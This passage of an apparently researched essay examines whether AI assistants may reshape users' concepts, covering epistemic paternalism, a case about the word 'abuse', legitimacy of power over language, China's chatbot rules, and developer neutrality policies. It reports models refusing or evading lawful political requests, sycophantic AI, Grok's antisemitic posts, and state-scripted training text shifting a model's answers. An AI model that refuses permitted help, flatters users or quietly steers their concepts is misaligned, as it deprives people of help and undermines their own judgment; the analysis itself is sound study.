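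These scores can hide mistakes like the one Claude Opus 4 made when it rated a criticism of a joke proof. In the proof, Bertie ought to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes that he ought to and all her beliefs are true. The criticism was that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the criticism between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its precision. A user who asked the model to check an objection to their concept of manipulation could get an equally confident verdict, and would need to follow the argument themselves to know whether to trust it.

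## Correcting people's concepts for their own good

An assistant might wrong a user by supplying a better concept without asking, even if the user would think more clearly with it. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with someone's inquiry or belief formation, without consulting them, to improve their knowledge or judgment.

### Evidence kept from jurors

The central example in Alvin Goldman's 1991 discussion is a court that keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury. The information is true and relevant, but people tend to give it too much weight, so jurors should judge better without it. Kitsik's *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering* sets out the three conditions under which the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij calls a practice epistemically paternalistic. The practice interferes with people's freedom to gather and weigh information as they see fit, it does so without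 consulting them or after ignoring their answer, and it aims to improve their epistemic situation. The court meets all three, since it limits what the jurors can consider, doesn't ask them, and does this to help them reach the true verdict.

These conditions also cover a lot of harmless behaviour. Someone who rounds the time to the nearest minute when telling it to a stranger is leaving out information for the stranger's benefit without asking. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this paternalism, but it hardly needs justifying. An assistant does much the same whenever it summarises an article. So meeting the three conditions doesn't show that a correction is wrong.

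### Sovereignty over one's own mind

Kitsik therefore picks out a narrower practice, which she calls "paternalistic cognitive engineering". Someone deliberately shapes how another person forms beliefs, relying on assumptions about how that person's mind works. They do this for the person's epistemic good but without consulting them, and the person could reasonably regard it as violating their sovereignty over their own beliefs. Sovereignty here means that competent adults have a territory, including their minds, that others may not treat in certain ways without consent.

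The word "reasonably" matters because people object to different things. Some resent a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, while others are grateful for it, and Kitsik thinks both attitudes are reasonable. But someone who feels invaded when another person politely argues against their politics has no reasonable complaint. On her account, people can reasonably object when someone exercises significant control over their beliefs in this way and could have persuaded, informed or educated them instead.

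One of her examples is a doctor who wants a patient to agree to an operation. The doctor says that the chance of survival is 99 percent, rather than that the chance of dying is 1 percent, because the patient is more likely to agree after hearing the first wording. Levy, who argues that nudges usually give people reasons, would say that the doctor is implicitly recommending the operation, and that a doctor's recommendation is a good reason to have it. On this view, the wording doesn't bypass the patient's rationality, though it may seem to.

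Kitsik replies that even if Levy is right, a patient who learns why the doctor chose those words could still feel wronged. The doctor gave a reason, but the way they gave it took too much control of the decision. They could have stated the recommendation openly, with the figures and reasoning behind it. For Kitsik, the wrong is therefore a loss of sovereignty, because a person can respond sensibly to every reason they receive and still have a complaint about how someone managed those reasons. Her reply is weak in assuming, without much argument, that it is reasonable to guard one's beliefs this closely.

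Concepts make some inferences easy. For example, "Boche", an old slur for Germans, makes it easy to infer that someone is cruel because they are German. Campaigners might drive the word out through style guides and social disapproval, hoping that people will then make this inference less often, even in private thought. Few people would object to losing the word, but the campaigners could instead explain why the stereotype is false, which would be slower but would leave people more in control of their own thinking. Kitsik treats this as a pro tanto reason against the campaign, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh.

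### Two ways to justify it

One justification for changing people's concepts without telling them is that it benefits them. Chance or someone with worse motives would shape their concepts anyway, so a well-meaning engineer may be an improvement. Kitsik answers that the engineer can also tell people how a word influences their thinking and offer them a better one. Some people might prefer not to be bothered with explanations. She compares this with hugging, where many people may welcome an unannounced hug, but since others would mind, it seems safer to ask.

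The other justification is the benefit to society. Ahlstrom-Vij defends withholding evidence from jurors by arguing that the welfare of the defendant and the alleged victims matters more than the jurors' claim to be left alone. The benefit must be more than the general gain from people knowing more. Otherwise it would be acceptable to play someone lectures on quantum mechanics while they sleep, an example Kitsik takes from Emma Bullock.

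Kitsik compares two campaigns to correct people's concepts. In one, activists use arguments and social pressure to stop football fans saying that one team is "raping" another. The metaphor encourages people to think of rape as a humiliation that the victim should have resisted harder, which is plainly false and harms victims. In the other, activists lobby dictionaries and institutions to impose Haslanger's definition of "woman", and dismiss anyone who objects. Kitsik finds the first campaign plausibly justified and the second much less so, partly because people can more reasonably disagree about which aspects of gender deserve attention. The second campaign also relies more on institutional power. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* raises the related worry that the governments and companies able to correct people on a large scale seem the least suited to doing it.

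In later work she asks how people can improve their epistemic environment, the surroundings that shape what they believe, without losing control of their own minds. The words other people use are part of that environment. She argues that governing one's own beliefs is not only a right but also an ideal and a duty. People given a perfectly designed vocabulary could still fall short of the ideal and the duty, because they would never have to examine their concepts. She proposes that people openly discuss the words they share. For example, someone whose friends say that only a boss can commit sexual harassment can ask them why they use the term that way. An assistant that quietly supplies good concepts gives its users no practice in asking such questions.

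### Two users and the word "abuse"

In an invented case, a man telling an assistant about his home life calls every disagreement "abuse", including his wife's wish to spend Christmas with her parents and her complaint about the dishes. A second user says that her partner held her by the throat but that this wasn't abuse because he has never hit her.

The second case is close to real ones. *Help-seeking for Intimate Partner Violence and Abuse*, which draws on interviews with civilian partners of UK military personnel, quotes a participant whose partner held them by the throat at the top of the stairs and threatened to drop them. The participant remarked that he threatened them instead of hitting them, "because that would be wrong". Another participant, describing insults and control that had become part of everyday life, said, "I didn't even realise it was abuse." *A Latent Class Analysis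 of Reproductive Coercion Experiences* describes similar testimony from women who had used a domestic violence shelter. They could say which behaviour was intolerable, but tended to change that limit when a partner crossed it.

The man's usage is an extreme form of something common. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* explains that the psychologist Nick Haslam included "abuse" among six concepts that have expanded to cover new kinds of behaviour and milder ones. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular readings of this trend, one that people are noticing harms they used to tolerate and the other that they have become over-sensitive. Both readings can be true of the same word. A wider concept of abuse lets the woman count a threat as abuse, but if it also covers an argument about dishes, the man can no longer use it to distinguish a dangerous marriage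 from a bad week.

An assistant should be slow to conclude that either user has the wrong concept. The man may be using "abuse" loosely for effect, or he may have left out the frightening parts of the story. The assistant has heard only one side, and its judgment may be poor. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) gave four models 475 posts from a relationship advice forum, each in four versions that differed only in the sexes of the two people. Two models flagged partner violence in roughly 12 to 20 percent of the posts, and the other two in roughly 30 to 40 percent. GPT flagged it in 17 percent of the posts when both people were men, but in 12 percent when the victim was a man and the other person was a woman. Nobody had established the right answers, and newer models may do better. But models that disagree this much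 can't all be applying the word correctly, and a man whose wife really was abusing him would have had reason to worry that some of them would correct him.

### Rewording, offering a distinction, or challenging

The assistant could change the man's wording without comment, answering with "argument" whenever he writes "abuse" until he starts saying "argument" too. If the assistant or its developer does this deliberately to improve his thinking, it meets Ahlstrom-Vij's three conditions. It also meets Kitsik's, because it relies on people's habit of picking up each other's words when the assistant could have explained the change. Not every change of word is like this, since the assistant has to call the events something, and "he attacked you" may be an accurate description of what happened to the woman.

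People can feel that they have lost something even when they see the rewording and it helps them. In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a stressful experience and then read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten in more constructive terms. Most felt less negative emotion afterwards, but participants also felt that the new version was less authentic and less their own. The study measured feelings about a text rather than changes in concepts. Still, participants could highlight, strike out or edit what they disliked, which is difficult for someone who hasn't noticed a change.

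The assistant could instead offer a distinction. It might say to the man, "Some people keep 'abuse' for a pattern where one person frightens or controls the other, and use other words for arguing a lot. Does either sound like home?" This consults him, because he can see the suggestion and refuse it, provided the assistant accepts his answer. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for AI companions, rewards a similar approach when users make sweeping negative judgments about themselves: the reply acknowledges the feeling and then raises a doubt the user is free to dismiss. It marks down "you should look at it differently" and gives its lowest mark to agreeing with the distorted judgment. These scoring criteria are not evidence that users think better afterwards.

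The assistant could challenge the man directly by saying, "That isn't abuse; you disagreed about the dishes." For Kitsik, this is not paternalistic cognitive engineering if the assistant gives its reasons, because it is arguing with him openly. But MacDonald and Duarte d'Almeida, in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, hold that interfering in other people's transformative choices is justified much less often than we tend to think, and they count attempts at rational persuasion as interference. Leaving a marriage is plausibly such a choice, and someone who decides that their marriage is abusive is already close to making it.

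Offering the distinction seems best for the man, since a blunt denial would do great harm if he has left something out. The assistant should be more direct with the woman, but mostly about the danger. It can tell her that pressure on the throat can kill, that many people count this as abuse even without hitting, and that she can get help without first deciding whether to call it abuse.

Simply agreeing with the man also carries risks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with an AI that took their side became less willing to repair the relationship, and that this AI mentioned the other person's perspective less often. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one and found that a single conversation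 did not make people blame the other person more. Neither result shows whether agreement changes anyone's concept of abuse. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try agreeable, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one. Many users would therefore choose not to be challenged, and an assistant that overrides that choice for their own good is acting paternalistically.

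### Is persuasion always available to a chatbot?

People who quietly engineer concepts usually justify it by saying that persuasion is too difficult. Campaigners against a slur can't reach everyone who uses it, and a court would need a lot of time to train every jury to resist its biases. A chatbot is already talking to the person and can add an explanation with almost no effort. Kitsik counts persuasion as available even when it is slow, expensive and somewhat less effective, so on her account there is very little excuse for a chatbot to reword "abuse" without saying so.

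This argument is mostly right, but the user has to make an effort to follow an explanation, even if the chatbot can give it easily. A man who has just had a row may want to be heard, and a discussion of definitions takes attention he doesn't have. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) warns that assistants used for notes or emotional support may correct statements that users only wanted them to keep track of. The assistant can avoid this without secretly changing the man's words, by waiting or by asking whether he wants its opinion.

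A better excuse is that persuasion might not work. Kitsik cites Edouard Machery and Eugen Fischer, who argue that people have limited conscious control over their concepts. The man might accept the distinction and still react to the next raised voice as abuse. But this is a reason to return to the subject openly, or to suggest that he practise on examples. Explicit persuasion may also work better than people expect. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) cites research in which conversations with a language model substantially reduced conspiracy beliefs that many had considered nearly impossible to shift. Those beliefs were about facts, though, and a concept of abuse may be harder to change.

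### Children, people in crisis, and people who ask

Kitsik's idea of sovereignty applies to reasonably competent adults. Children get most of their concepts from adults without being consulted, and some badly need a concept they lack. *Hermeneutical Injustice and Child Victims of Abuse* (Lo, 2022) describes children who don't know what abuse is, or believe myths about it, and so can't understand what is happening to them. If a child describes being hurt, an assistant should say plainly that adults are not allowed to do this and help the child find a safe adult to tell. It can't sensibly ask the child's permission first. But Lo also argues that adults' authority makes it harder for children to make sense of their own experience, and a confident chatbot could become another authority that a child can't question. The assistant should therefore keep to what is clear and widely accepted.

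An adult in crisis may be less able to weigh reasons for a few hours, which could justify more pressure during those hours but not a lasting change to their concepts. Their refusals still count. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) presents a scheme for classifying replies to suicidal users, in which a refusal to contact anyone else stands for the rest of the conversation, even if the topic changes. The scheme separately records whether the chatbot still encourages outside help and whether it endorses the user's decision to talk only to the chatbot. The same separation would help the woman. If she says, "Don't call it abuse," the assistant can stop using the word without agreeing with her, and go on talking about how to keep her safe.

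Correcting people who ask for it seems to be the easy case, since Ahlstrom-Vij's non-consultation condition doesn't hold. If the man says, "Tell me when I'm exaggerating," the assistant can tell him. Consent isn't always necessary. *HumanAgencyBench* treats unrequested correction of misinformation as support for a user's agency, because a false belief can lead people to act against their own goals. That reasoning is weaker for a contested concept, where the user's goals may be part of the dispute.

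Consent to correction also covers only what the person had in mind. The man asked the assistant to tell him, so he has not agreed to silent rewording, and he can change his mind. Suppose the woman makes the same request because her partner keeps telling her she exaggerates. She has consented, but her request may itself result from the abuse, and an assistant that simply carried it out would help her partner narrow her concept further. It would do better to ask her who says she exaggerates, and about what.

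## Legitimacy as dispersed power over language

Suppose an assistant always asked permission before suggesting a better concept of abuse, gave its reasons, and was right. If a hundred million people accepted the suggestion, one company would still have decided where a society draws the line between abuse and an ordinary quarrel. Some philosophers would worry about this even if the line were good, because the company could later use the same power to draw it badly.

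### Keeping concepts hard to impose

In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2021) argue that the difficulty of getting people to use a better concept is worth keeping, though conceptual engineers usually regard this "implementation problem" as a misfortune. Queloz and Bieber think a society could largely remove the difficulty by setting up institutions that choose concepts and enforce the choice through education, training and the rules for entering a profession. How much control anyone has over a society's concepts is therefore partly a political decision.

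Their first argument draws on political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which starts from the historical record of what powerful people do to weaker ones. On this view, an institution should have only as much power as we would risk seeing in the wrong hands. A body with the power to improve everyone's concept of harassment could later use that power to make the concept worse. The argument covers companies as well as governments, because Shklar's basic distinction is between the powerful and the weak rather than between public and private.

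Queloz and Bieber argue that a concept can leave people only one reasonable conclusion, even though they still decide what it applies to. Power over concepts may therefore be no less dangerous than power over beliefs. For example, a government could get everyone to call any government "legitimate" if it keeps order and pays pensions on time. If that government does both, its citizens have to conclude that it is legitimate, even if it has jailed the opposition.

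This leads to their second argument, about democracy. A democratic government needs the consent of the people it governs, who give or withhold it partly by judging whether the government is legitimate. A government that controls the concept of legitimacy can therefore produce the consent that is supposed to limit it. Queloz and Bieber imagine a country with free elections and a powerful Ministry of Conceptual Engineering. Even if elected representatives voted on each new concept before the ministry enforced it, the country would become less democratic over time, because the ministry's earlier work would shape how voters understood their interests at the next election.

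Both arguments give pro tanto reasons, which weaken as the degree of control falls. They also treat control from the top as the way to make a concept spread easily. A campaign could instead win over the people whom others look to on some question, and let their usage spread. If it relies on reasons, and its opponents can do the same, there is little undemocratic about it. But a campaign that threatens to shame anyone who refuses the new usage is coercive, even without control from the top. Legitimacy therefore depends on whether people can contest the change. An assistant that openly persuades a hundred million users avoids much of the objection, but its developer could also use it to try to change their concepts without telling them.

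### Doctors, lawyers and three checks

Queloz and Bieber accept central control over concepts in some professions. Doctors need to mean the same thing by a diagnosis, so the World Health Organization publishes and periodically revises the International Classification of Diseases. Lawyers also need shared concepts and recognised ways of changing them.

Even there, Queloz and Bieber want three checks. The body in charge should control concepts only within a restricted domain. It should be transparent, declaring openly when it is changing a concept. And it should be accountable, for instance by letting members vote its leaders out. The first check supports the third because people outside the domain can judge the body by concepts it doesn't control.

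The International Astronomical Union does fairly well by these standards. It voted publicly on a definition of "planet" for its own use, although the schoolteachers who adopted the definition had no vote. A general-purpose assistant does worse on the first check, because the same system answers questions about arthritis, manipulation and political legitimacy. Its developer could be more transparent by publishing the meanings it wants the assistant to give disputed words. Users who dislike those meanings can switch to another assistant, which provides some accountability, but only if they notice the problem and the alternatives differ.

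Schools are a harder case because children have to attend and mostly can't choose which concepts they learn. Queloz and Bieber accept this for arithmetic and geometry but not for political concepts, because liberal democracies respect people's freedom to understand justice or equality differently from one another and from the state. They admit that no sharp line separates acceptable from unacceptable control. They write that if we rejected every concept that had spread partly through someone's power, we would have none left.

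### When the existing concepts are already bad

One objection is that making concepts hard to change protects existing ones. For centuries, the concept of rape excluded a husband's rape of his wife, and every year of delay in changing it harmed women.

Queloz and Bieber give two answers. The first is that the liberalism of fear is mainly concerned with abuses of the power to control concepts, and that oppressive concepts are only one product of such abuse, "and hardly the worst". This does little for people who live under an oppressive concept. The second answer is better. People who already have power are likely to capture any new institution for changing concepts, and they often benefit from the concepts that need changing. A US ministry of concepts in 1975 might well have sided with the officials who said that Carmita Wood had left her job for "personal reasons".

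Still, a concept that is hard to impose need not be hard to argue for. The women who named sexual harassment needed a public meeting, sympathetic reporters and courts that would hear them. A society can make these easier to get without giving anyone the power to enforce a definition, and an AI assistant could contribute by helping people put new complaints into words.

### Who has the authority to change a concept?

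In *The New Philosopher-Kings*, Smyth asks what entitles anyone to change other people's concepts. Smyth thinks conceptual engineers too often treat concepts as tools and judge them only by their effects, although some concepts are part of who people are. "Gay" was once a slur for homosexual men, and many of them later reclaimed it with pride. Returning the word to its old meaning of "carefree" would wrong them, whatever good came of it. Smyth holds that people have this claim against their community, or against someone able to change the whole community's usage. An AI provider that could shift everyone's usage could therefore wrong them by using the word in a way that would wrong nobody if one person did it.

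For Smyth, a person has authority to revise a shared concept only if they can truthfully connect their aims and methods to strong reasons that the affected people already have. Most of those people, if well informed and reflective, would have to see strong reasons to endorse the change. They needn't actually agree, and no individual has a veto. The requirement doesn't apply to someone who adds a new concept, as Kate Manne did with "himpathy", her word for excessive sympathy towards powerful men.

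Smyth applies the test to two cases. Haslanger once proposed defining racial groups by their subordination or privilege, with the aim of ending both. The philosopher Chike Jeffers objects that being Black also involves joy, and pride in what Black people have contributed to culture. Smyth sees no bias or factual mistake in this attachment, so the proposal fails. (Haslanger has since said that she mainly meant to provoke discussion.)

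Extending "marriage" to same-sex couples passes the test, because Smyth attributes most of the opposition to prejudice and false beliefs. Smyth cites figures from around the mid-1990s in which nearly half of American opponents reported disgust towards gay and lesbian people, and about as many thought that people choose to be gay. Given these figures, many opponents could have had only one of these attitudes, or neither.

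A weakness of the test is that someone has to decide whose objections count as bias. A powerful institution can easily decide that its critics are misinformed, which is the kind of abuse Queloz and Bieber fear. People who claim Smyth's kind of authority therefore shouldn't be the only judges of whether they have it.

In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) asks instead why people should accept a new concept's authority. He argues that greater precision or consistency generally isn't enough unless people were already looking for it. Astronomers were looking for precision when they redefined "planet", but the user with the fitness app was not.

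### Heroism in Nazi Germany

Totalitarian language is the standard example of illegitimate conceptual change. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the ruling party designs Newspeak, a language meant to make rebellious thoughts impossible. The word "equal" loses its political sense, so "all men are equal" can mean only that they are the same size, weight or strength, which is plainly false. This fictional example illustrates what removing a concept would involve, but it doesn't show that any state has managed it.

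Victor Klemperer's account of Nazi Germany is evidence that the public use of a word can shape the concept people learn. Queloz and Bieber quote his observation that after the war, young people who sincerely wanted to correct their education still clung to Nazi ways of thinking. Conversations became confused as soon as somebody mentioned heroism. For twelve years, newspapers, radio and schoolbooks had increasingly reserved the word for soldiers and reckless bravery in battle. The young people had learned the concept from these examples, as a child learns "cruel", without needing a definition.

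Klemperer's testimony suggests that the regime changed thought as well as speech, because the habit outlasted the people who had rewarded it. But he was one observer, and the people he described had grown up with hardly any other examples of how the word was used. Older Germans had learned it before 1933 and could compare the two uses.

Historians of the Soviet Union describe a more mixed picture. Stephen Kotkin's *Magnetic Mountain* (1995) shows how people in the steel city of Magnitogorsk learned to "speak Bolshevik", presenting themselves in official terms to get by. They had to take part as if they believed, whether or not they did. Jochen Hellbeck's *Revolution on My Mind* (2006) examines diaries from the Stalin years and finds that the official language had reached some people's private thinking. They used it on themselves, trying to become better Soviet citizens. Alexei Yurchak's *Everything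 Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005) describes people in the last Soviet decades who repeated the required phrases and voted for the required resolutions while paying little attention to their literal meaning.

Mao's government went further in prescribing speech. Ji Fengyuan's *Linguistic Engineering* (2004) describes how it taught a new political vocabulary, gave old words new meanings and had the population recite slogans. Recitation is weak evidence of what people thought, since refusing to join in could be dangerous. These histories suggest that a state can control public speech much more reliably than private concepts. Private concepts seem most vulnerable when people learn a word young and meet no competing use of it.

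### What an AI provider could share

The Nazi campaign was wrong in several ways. The regime coerced people, had a near-monopoly on public language, suppressed rival uses of words, and concealed what it was doing to the concept. Its message was also bad, because it taught young men to admire dying in a war of conquest.

An AI provider can't imprison anyone, which is an enormous moral difference. But coercion seems to have affected the concept of heroism mostly indirectly. The threat of punishment kept other examples out of the newspapers, and people learned the concept from the examples that remained. If a provider could keep other examples from people without threatening anyone, the absence of threats would be less reassuring than it looks.

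A provider could gain something like a monopoly simply by being popular, and rival providers would not prevent this if their models used disputed words in the same way. The provider could suppress a rival meaning by never mentioning it, as the assistant did when it treated "manipulation" as a word for lying. It could conceal this without effort, since each user sees only their own conversation. It could also favour meanings that make its own conduct hard to criticise. Its influence would still be much weaker than state control, because users would have friends, books and other websites. Whether AI could give anyone state-like control over a language is a separate question.

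These features don't matter equally. Bad content made the Nazi campaign much worse, but it wasn't the only fault. If the Nazis had used the same methods to restrict "hero" to people who rescue others from fires, the campaign would have been far less harmful. But young people would still have struggled to ask whether a nurse or a strike leader could be a hero, and the regime could have changed the meaning again the following year. Concealment seems most dangerous when combined with monopoly, because someone who regularly hears another use of a word has a chance of noticing that their own has changed.

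### China's rules for chatbots

A state can also influence people's language by telling AI companies what their chatbots may say. China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI, and its requirements concern political values directly. (US rules take a different approach, asking for ideological neutrality in AI systems that the federal government buys.)

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in 2023. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* reports that Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The official list of core socialist values includes democracy, freedom and the rule of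 law, so a chatbot that upholds them has to use those words in a sense compatible with one-party rule.

Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. CEIAS, a research institute, reports that 611 generative AI services had registered by November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect that month as a national standard. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questions how far anyone can enforce its stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

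Rules for AI companions followed on 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) presents them mainly as protection against emotional dependency, with reminders after two hours of continuous use. But the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that Article 8 also bans companions from producing content that violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own.

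In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that, according to the regulator, four leading Chinese AI services (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot) had tightened their review of training and output content. The campaign's declared targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, so the tighter review did not necessarily involve political vocabulary.

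The restrictions on political content do badly on Queloz and Bieber's checks. They apply to general-purpose chatbots rather than a single profession. The government publishes the rules, which provides some transparency, but users can't tell which answers the rules have affected. Chinese citizens also can't vote out the people who wrote the rules.

### What the models say

Pan and Xu asked nine models released between 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the others refused less than 3 percent. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that general differences in technology or training don't explain all of it. The study was observational, so it can't show that the rules caused the refusals.

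When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". That statement may be true, but a user who learned to apply the concept of "management" to such cases would miss the questions people ask about "censorship", such as who is hiding what from whom.

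In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models requests about lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the setting. In English, four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. American models showed a smaller version of the same pattern, refusing 23 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, so Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation.

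The Chinese models also often refused to help with organising even when it favoured the government. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24 percent of requests merely to express support for it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and elsewhere shrank considerably, but 23 percent of the models' political answers evaded the question, compared with 2 percent in English. Evasion is harder to recognise than refusal. Refusing to help with a petition removes examples from which people might learn what petitions are for, even though it doesn't redefine the word. Nazi newspapers similarly left out heroes who weren't soldiers. Neither study tested whether users' concepts changed.

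A state can also influence models it doesn't regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese training text for wording from news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found substantial overlap in 1.6 percent of the documents, and in up to 24 percent of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. After they further trained Llama 2, an American model, on 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

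When Waight and colleagues asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes. After retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflected "people's democracy". People could agree on every fact about how China chooses its leaders and still disagree about that answer, so the training had changed how the model used "democracy" as well as how favorably it described China. A version trained on ordinary Chinese web text still described the country as autocratic.

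Llama 2 is an old model, and nobody outside the major companies knows how closely this resembles their training. But Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models, which described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. A user who reads such an answer sees no sign that a government wrote some of the model's training text. Competition between AI companies gives limited protection, because rivals can train models on the same state-written text.

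## Neutrality of AI systems on contested values

Companies and governments might use AI assistants to spread the concepts they prefer. One remedy is to build assistants that don't promote any particular concept. When a user asks what "fair" or "woman" means, such an assistant would describe the rival concepts and the reasons people give for them, and let the user choose.

### The case for holding back

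People who disagree deeply about values use the same few AI assistants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. People of every party need civil servants' help with matters such as pensions, and would rather not be pressed to support a particular party when they get it.

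The best argument for restraint is based on which rule people would choose before knowing whose concepts the developer favours. Someone who wants every assistant to teach Haslanger's definition of "woman" would be dismayed by one that taught Byrne's, and vice versa. An assistant that describes both definitions is neither side's first choice, but both sides can accept it without trusting the developer's judgment about gender.

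Users would have little reason to trust a software company's judgment about what makes a tax fair. The company has no special standing on the question, and if it gets the answer wrong, the error affects all its users at once.

Restraint also takes little away from users, who can still adopt either of two concepts of fairness after hearing both. If they hear only one, they may not know there was a choice. An assistant can hold back on values while being blunt about facts. For example, it can say exactly who would pay a new tax and how much, but leave open whether the tax is fair.

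### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One of these is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

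Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar in philosophy to the old and quoted a passage that warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may raise things the user might care about on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. By that standard, an assistant can't justify narrowing a user's concept of manipulation on the grounds that the user would probably come to approve.

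In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) told its models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Steering could include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to discuss a controversy. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI told them to generally describe laws, norms and differing views without taking a stance. But it told them to say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

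These were defaults, and developers building products on OpenAI's models could change them. A developer could instruct a model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. For its own product, ChatGPT, OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden instructions.

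Anthropic's approach to contested topics is similar. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on its answers, and not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. This last rule resembles the philosophers' bypassing account and covers much more than lying. If the assistant in the fitness app case worked under it, the assistant could not take "manipulation" to mean only lying.

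Anthropic writes that it generally has no special definition of "good" or "ethical" in mind, and means whatever the words normally mean. It adds that ordinary moral talk may turn out to be culturally contingent or confused, and leaves that question open. OpenAI's 2025 list of definitions covers technical terms such as "token" and "developer", but no moral terms.

Relying on the ordinary meaning of "good" is modest, since Anthropic doesn't claim the right to define goodness. But people who use the word in its ordinary sense still disagree about what is good, so someone has to interpret it when Anthropic trains Claude. If semantic externalism is right, a change in how people use "good" could also change what the constitution requires of Claude, even if the document's text stays the same.

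In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend anchoring the undefined terms in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would give critics a public text to cite, which a company's private interpretation doesn't provide. It wouldn't end disputes over meaning, though. The Universal Declaration bans torture without defining it, so it wouldn't settle the two speakers' disagreement about waterboarding.

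In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published instructions telling its chatbot, Grok, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The company removed the second instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Both OpenAI and xAI would describe their aim as objectivity, but OpenAI's rules direct attention towards views with wide acceptance and good evidence, while xAI told Grok to distrust a whole class of established sources.

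### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) sets two principles for these purchases: models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

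The order applies only to models the government buys, though a company may find it easier to train one model for both the government and the public. It also lets sellers meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, for instance by showing the government a model's standing instructions.

The order is not neutral about concepts. It gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma, and counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Americans disagree about whether "systemic racism" is a useful concept. A model that described the concept and the objections to it would seem neutral in the ordinary sense. A cautious seller might still train its model to avoid the term, and users would then lose a concept that one side relies on.

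The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* makes a related criticism, that Anthropic is moving Claude into line with current political demands. The criticism is based on Anthropic's training, which rewards answers the company calls neutral, and these can include a line about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The wording alone doesn't prove a political motive, since a model that had leaned left would need some correction whoever was in power. But it shows that developers have to decide where the middle is, and that their answer may change with the government.

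### Measuring even-handedness

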